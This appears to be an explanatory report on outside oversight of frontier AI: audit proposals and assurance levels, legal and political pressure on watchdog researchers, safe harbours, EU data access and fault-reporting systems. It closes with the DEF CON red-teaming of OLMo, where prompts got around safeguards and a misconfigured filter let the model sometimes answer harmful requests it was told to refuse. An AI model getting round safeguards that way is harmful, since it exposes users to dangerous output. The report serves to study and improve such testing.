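Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies in other industries already share sensitive material with financial auditors, potential buyers of the business and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that the company won't share directly, but the auditor would have to check that the summary was faithful.

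The restriction on internal-only models in Transluce's pilot is harder to defend. Details of these models may be commercially valuable, but Apollo's argument implies that some of the most serious risks arise while a model is still internal. The board's safety committee will see the full findings and has the authority over OpenAI to act on them, but if it doesn't act, the public won't know whether it should have.

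### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues set out a more ambitious system in January 2026, several months before the companies' pledges. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

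- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of models or user data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

Auditors would examine the whole company, because a safe model can still cause harm if the company's security or management is poor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which mainly checks results after a system is in use, from "assurance", which also examines how people build and manage the system. Much of the work described here would be assurance in that sense.

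The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors get more non-public information and look more broadly at the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

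These labels would show the level of each audit. Without them, two companies can each announce that an independent auditor has examined them, even if one auditor spent six days reading selected transcripts and the other spent months checking internal systems. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions held, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. That matters because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

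To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for lenient terms. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a nonprofit body that could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. The government would give final approval to that body's standards.

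The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it. These staff also know the practical obstacles better than most people. A more serious weakness is that the plan depends on companies agreeing to much deeper scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers and government buyers could give companies a reason to agree.

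### The 2026 White House commitments and Illinois's 2028 audits

The first broad commitment to hire auditors came from the White House. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

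Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards are set, an auditor can learn how a company works but can't assess whether it meets them. The hiring deadline also gives companies a reason to choose whichever firm is available, and few organisations have experience with frontier models.

OpenAI says its embedded pilot fulfills its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI could therefore keep its commitments to the White House while giving auditors less access than Altman publicly promised.

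An Illinois law signed in July is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and could show whether a company has dealt with the previous year's findings, provided that auditors report them in a comparable way. New York City's hiring audits are also annual, but their published summaries usually leave out too much for such comparisons.

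A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed organisations to verify the companies' safety work, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Licensing could keep out unqualified auditors, but a company allowed to choose its own licensed auditor could still pick the most lenient one.

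## Lawsuits, government pressure and legal protection for those who test AI

Evaluators who work inside OpenAI or Anthropic have the company's permission to be there. Most other monitors test without permission, and a company that dislikes their findings can close their accounts or sue them. A government can demand their records, cut off their income or try to deport them. The best-documented cases concern social media and news ratings rather than AI outputs, but several of the targets also test AI:

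| Organisation | Work that led to the dispute | Work on AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Hate speech and misinformation on X | Estimate of Grok's sexualised images |
| Media Matters, a left-leaning US media watchdog | Advertisements beside extremist posts on X | Racist AI-made videos on TikTok |
| AlgorithmWatch | How Instagram ranks posts | Chatbots' answers about elections |
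| NewsGuard | Reliability ratings of news sites | False claims in chatbots' answers |

Test accounts, automated collection and data donated by volunteers can also show both what a news feed displays and what a chatbot tells people, so a ruling about research on one will probably affect research on the other. X, which is suing the CCDH, also belongs to xAI, the developer whose images the CCDH counted in January 2026.

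### Contracts, bans and computer-misuse law

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which are a contract. X's terms forbade users to scrape the site (copy data from it automatically) without the company's consent. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users forbade them to extract output "automatically or programmatically". A company can sue a tester who breaks such terms, but it can close the tester's account more quickly and without going to court.

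The artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of film stills. In January 2024, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that Midjourney had banned him after he posted his first results, and again after he opened a new account. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that anyone who used the service to try to infringe copyright could face legal action or a permanent ban. A company has good reason to ban people who copy films, but this rule also covers people testing whether the generator copies films.

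American testers also used to worry about going to prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, and some prosecutors and companies argued that this included breaking a website's terms. Christian Sandvig, one of the researchers who had proposed testing algorithms for discrimination, joined other academics in challenging the law in 2016. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the act. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law further, holding that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have.

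These rulings help black-box testers, who mostly send a chatbot questions that any user could send. They don't stop a company from suing for breach of contract, and they don't apply outside the United States.

### Facebook's actions in 2021

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising on Facebook by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were shown them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose names were already public.

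Facebook also cited a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator. Within days, an FTC official wrote publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research formed after this dispute and now has about 500 members in 47 countries, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

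AlgorithmWatch used a similar extension, with about 1,500 volunteers, to study Instagram, which Facebook owned. It reported that pictures showing bare skin were more likely to appear in people's feeds. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and ended the project in July because it could not afford to fight a company of that size. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it was protecting users' privacy.

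No court ruled on either dispute. The privacy argument has some merit, because volunteers can consent to share their own data but not the posts their friends made for a limited audience. The argument is weaker for donated chatbot conversations, which usually involve only one person, though people type private details about others into them.

### X's lawsuits against its critics

X sued the CCDH in July 2023. It said the CCDH had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used another charity's login to reach X data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. According to X, the CCDH then picked out unrepresentative posts to make the site look full of hate. X said at least eight advertisers paused their spending after seeing the CCDH's reports and at least five more put off planned campaigns, costing it tens of millions of dollars.

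X sued the CCDH for breach of contract, computer misuse and interference with X's Brandwatch contract, but not for defamation. To win a defamation case, X would have had to show that the reports were false, and probably that the CCDH knew they were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. Suing over how the CCDH collected the data let X claim the same advertising losses without proving either.

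A federal judge in California dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al.* in March 2024, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Breyer, 2024). The advertisers had left because of the content of the reports, so X could not recover the lost advertising revenue by suing over the scraping. X had also spent more than $5,000 investigating the Brandwatch access, but the computer-misuse law covers only technological harm, which X had not shown.

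X appealed, complaining that the judge had turned a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" into one about free speech, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting the CCDH. Nayar, who co-wrote the foundation's account of the brief, says the lawsuit is an attempt to stifle criticism. The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and had yet to rule, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical of X's claims.

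A win for the CCDH would not give researchers a general right to scrape. Breyer's ruling depended largely on the kind of losses X claimed, so a company that sued over different losses, such as the cost of servers overloaded by a scraper, might do better. Companies could still close researchers' accounts.

X's case against Media Matters has lasted almost as long and gone much worse for the defendant. In November 2023, Media Matters published screenshots of well-known brands' ads next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Within days, X sued in Texas for business disparagement, a claim that someone has damaged a company by publishing falsehoods about it. X said Media Matters had set up an account to follow only extremists and big brands, then refreshed the page until the pairings appeared. X also said that no other user had seen such a pairing for some of the brands.

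Even if X is right about the method, the screenshots show that its safeguards could fail, but not how often. The same dispute could easily arise over a chatbot if a tester tried a prompt 500 times and published only the worst answer.

The case against the CCDH was dismissed early because California has an anti-SLAPP law, which targets lawsuits meant to silence people (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). The law lets a judge dismiss a weak claim about speech on a public issue before the expensive stages begin. Federal courts in Texas don't apply Texas's version, so Media Matters has tried to move its own case to California. In July 2025 an appeals court ordered the trial court to reconsider the request (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). But the case was still in Texas in April 2026, when the judge ordered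 Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A US court had blocked those suits, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. Media Matters said it had by then spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). A company can therefore impose heavy legal costs on a critic without winning, which may deter smaller groups.

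Early dismissal under California's anti-SLAPP law has also become less secure. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Hear Early Appeal in Speech Rights Case* (2025) reports that, in a dispute between two neighbouring businesses, the court ruled that a defendant whose anti-SLAPP motion fails in federal court can't appeal immediately. A researcher whose motion was denied might have to pay to defend the whole case before a higher court reviewed the denial.

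### The FTC, Media Matters and NewsGuard

In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters and NewsGuard civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. It said it was looking into collusion in the advertising industry, and it suspected that watchdogs had helped organise boycotts of conservative media. An advertiser can legally avoid a website on its own, but competing advertisers who agree to boycott it may break competition law, even if everything they have heard about the site is true. Both organisations said the FTC was punishing them for their speech.

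The demand to Media Matters went well beyond its dealings with advertisers. An order from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) lists some of what the FTC wanted:

- all communications with anyone else about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation
- all the group's studies of advertising on social media and other digital platforms
- the data and code needed to replicate those studies
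- its regular financial statements and budgets

Good researchers often publish their data and code voluntarily, but giving a regulator every conversation about that data and code is different, particularly if some of their sources work for the companies they study.

Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand, finding that the agency had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus". Federal judges had already blocked similar investigations by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. Even so, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

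The FTC appealed, telling the court that it was investigating possible collusion, not retaliating (Law360, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission et al*). It settled in May 2026. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC withdrew the demand, promised never to send a similar one and stated in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation.

NewsGuard has had less success. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC asked for records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and journalistic work, along with the names of its employees since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before it went to court in February 2026.

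By then NewsGuard had a bigger problem than paperwork, because the FTC was limiting advertising agencies' use of its ratings. Agencies used them to keep clients' advertisements off unreliable sites. When two of the largest agency groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merged, the FTC approved the deal on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. The FTC later reached a settlement with three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, that bars them from steering clients' money according to views about the accuracy of news reporting or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks.

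The FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made things worse because it drove away more customers. In April, a judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October the appeals judges also asked what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

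In November 2024, before becoming the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. NewsGuard sees this as proof that he had decided the case in advance. The FTC says that NewsGuard has misrepresented his remarks and can't show retaliation, according to Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the FTC accuses the company of trying to suppress conservative speech, and NewsGuard says a vindictive power is forcing it to submit.

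The FTC may be right that a few large agencies shouldn't apply one company's blacklist to all their clients by default. But a lasting ban on viewpoints about accuracy goes further than stopping collusion, because it would also bind agencies that had never colluded. The dispute could indirectly affect NewsGuard's tests of chatbots. If NewsGuard loses advertising customers, it will depend more on the AI developers that buy its data, which are the companies it grades.

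### Visa bans on researchers and campaigners

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to censor Americans. They were:

- Imran Ahmed, the British head of the CCDH
- Clare Melford, who leads the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated news sites for the risk of disinformation
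- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German charity for victims of online abuse
- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties under EU law

Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the government also declared him deportable, under a law that applies to people whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy (JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025)). Ahmed sued, and on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him, according to Arab News' *Judge grants injunction blocking US from detaining British anti-disinformation activist* (2025). The CCDH published its estimate of Grok's images four weeks later.

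The policy extended beyond the five. That month the State Department also told visa officers to search the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which let skilled foreigners work in the United States. Officers were to look for past work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, and try to find those applicants ineligible. AI companies also employ people in these jobs, so the policy could have kept out staff who fix chatbots' faults as well as outsiders who find them.

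The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, to which the CCDH belongs, challenged the policy in March 2026. The government's lawyers said it was aimed at people who help foreign governments censor Americans, and that someone with no such ties who simply argued for content moderation had "nothing to fear". Judge James Boasberg agreed that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. But when he asked, the lawyers couldn't say how the private researchers and campaigners on the list were connected with any foreign government's power.

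Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it penalised people who wanted platforms to moderate more but not those who wanted them to moderate less. The suspension lasts while the case continues and covers everyone, not only the coalition's members. He did not rule on whether the government may exclude or deport any particular person, including Ahmed. On 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify what the suspension covered, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

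By July the coalition had stopped holding events in the United States because of the policy. Some of its foreign members had also narrowed their research, turned down invitations to speak or withheld contributions to its reports, and a few had made plans to leave the country.

### Depending on the courts

Monitors who take no orders or money from a government still need the courts to protect them from other parts of the state. Judges protected Media Matters from three investigations and gave Ahmed time to fight his deportation. They also stopped X, at least for now, from making the CCDH pay for decisions made by X's advertisers.

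That protection is slow and uneven. The visa policy was in force for more than a year before Boasberg suspended it. NewsGuard and Media Matters received demands from the same regulator in the same month, but only one got an injunction. A court can also help only those organisations that survive long enough to use it. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, faced a congressional subpoena, broad demands for documents and private lawsuits. It lost its funding and its leaders, and wound down in 2024.

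All this happened in a country whose constitution protects speech unusually strongly. In countries where judges won't rule against the government, officials could probably end a monitoring project through informal pressure alone.

### Company safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Software companies have long made such promises to security researchers. AI testers need slightly more protection, because they may have to ask for harmful material to find out whether the system will produce it. An automated filter cannot distinguish a researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions from someone who wants to make a bomb.

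In 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues asked AI developers to commit to protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. To protect accounts, developers could, for instance, let a university vouch for researchers in advance or give banned testers a proper appeal. Several leading developers had already promised not to sue people who followed their rules for reporting security holes, but these promises mostly left out tests for bias or false information and did little for someone who had lost an account.

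A company that voluntarily promises to protect testers still decides what counts as good faith, and it can change the policy after an embarrassing report. Its promise doesn't bind prosecutors, regulators or other companies whose data the tester used. But a published policy would give a tester like Southen something to appeal to, and a judge would probably take it into account if the company later sued.

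### Access to data under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by obliging the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data. This obligation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them. Researchers studying risks to society can request public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, academics approved by a national regulator have also been able to apply for non-public data.

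Researchers have not always received the data they have a right to. X refused requests from AlgorithmWatch and from the researchers who later measured Grok's images. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking the act's transparency rules, partly because it had obstructed researchers. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on the American people, and the visa bans followed within three weeks. One of the State Department's public reasons for the bans was a petition asking for researchers' access to platform data, the kind of access the EU was enforcing.

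The act covers chatbots only in part. It covers what Grok posts on X, because X is a designated platform. It should also cover Google's AI Overviews, which are part of a designated search engine. In January 2026, it did not cover Grok's own website and app.

The act's strictest duties apply to search engines and online platforms, which publish what their users post, with user numbers above the threshold. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over that threshold. A chatbot that searches the web looks somewhat like a search engine, but one that writes a private answer from its training fits neither category well. Researchers can't use the act to request a service's data until the Commission decides that the service belongs in one of these categories.

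Giving researchers access to private conversations would also raise serious privacy problems, but they could learn a lot without reading any. For example, a developer could tell them how often its chatbot refused election questions in each language, or how many image requests its filters blocked before and after a change. Outsiders had to estimate such figures for Gemini and Grok.

### Where reports of faults go

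A tester who is free to look for faults still has to report them to someone who can fix them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, run by developers, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Many AI researchers didn't know the reporting systems existed, or couldn't tell which one to use. Some companies had two or three addresses for different kinds of fault. Google, for instance, defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three of them in its main programme, and sent reports about harmful content elsewhere. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and anonymity matters to anyone worried about a lawsuit or their visa.

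Recipients rarely pass a report on to other developers by default, so someone who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of five companies' chatbots has to fill in five different forms. The forms in the survey had between seven and 53 fields. Testers prefer short forms, but developers need detail. They can't easily investigate a report that "Claude gave a dangerous answer" unless they know the version and whether the tester used the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

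Only one of the 12 gave guidance on images of child sexual abuse. A tester who finds such an image might save it as evidence and attach it to the report, but having or sending one can be a crime whatever the motive. Anyone who tested Grok in January 2026 risked breaking the law in this way.

Longpre and colleagues built a shared form, FLARE-AI, with six required questions and others that depend on the answers. It can send one report to several developers, security organisations and databases at once. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to shape the form, so those companies are more likely to read the reports they receive. It should save testers a good deal of work, but it can't make developers fix anything, and a private report puts less pressure on them than one with a publication date.

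Developers' main complaint is that many reports are poor, and a large exercise in August 2024 gave that complaint some support. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people looked for faults in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partners judged each report and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

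The panel sent most reports back at the first stage because the faults they described seemed insignificant. Typically, a participant had found one prompt that produced a harmful answer. Everyone already knew this could happen, since no safeguard stops everything. The panel wanted evidence of a pattern, such as a type of request that the safeguards regularly missed. It also found that some reports made claims their own data didn't support.

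The panel was judging its own side's model, so its view that most faults were insignificant deserves a little caution. But it had reasonable grounds for asking for more than one example, and it changed the rules when they discouraged people. It began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic fault. After the first day, it stopped paying for single prompts that got around the safeguards because participants had sent in so many.

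One security engineer was frustrated when the panel at first refused to accept single prompts. The panel then began making $50 payments for those that got around the safeguards, which kept him going, but he was frustrated again when the payments stopped. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to test for patterns. He left with $2,350, including a prize for the best body of work.

The organisers also recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Such a record would have settled much of X's argument with Media Matters. A record like this can also embarrass the developer. While reviewing the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had set up OLMo's safety filter wrongly. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the model an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer, and the model sometimes answered anyway.
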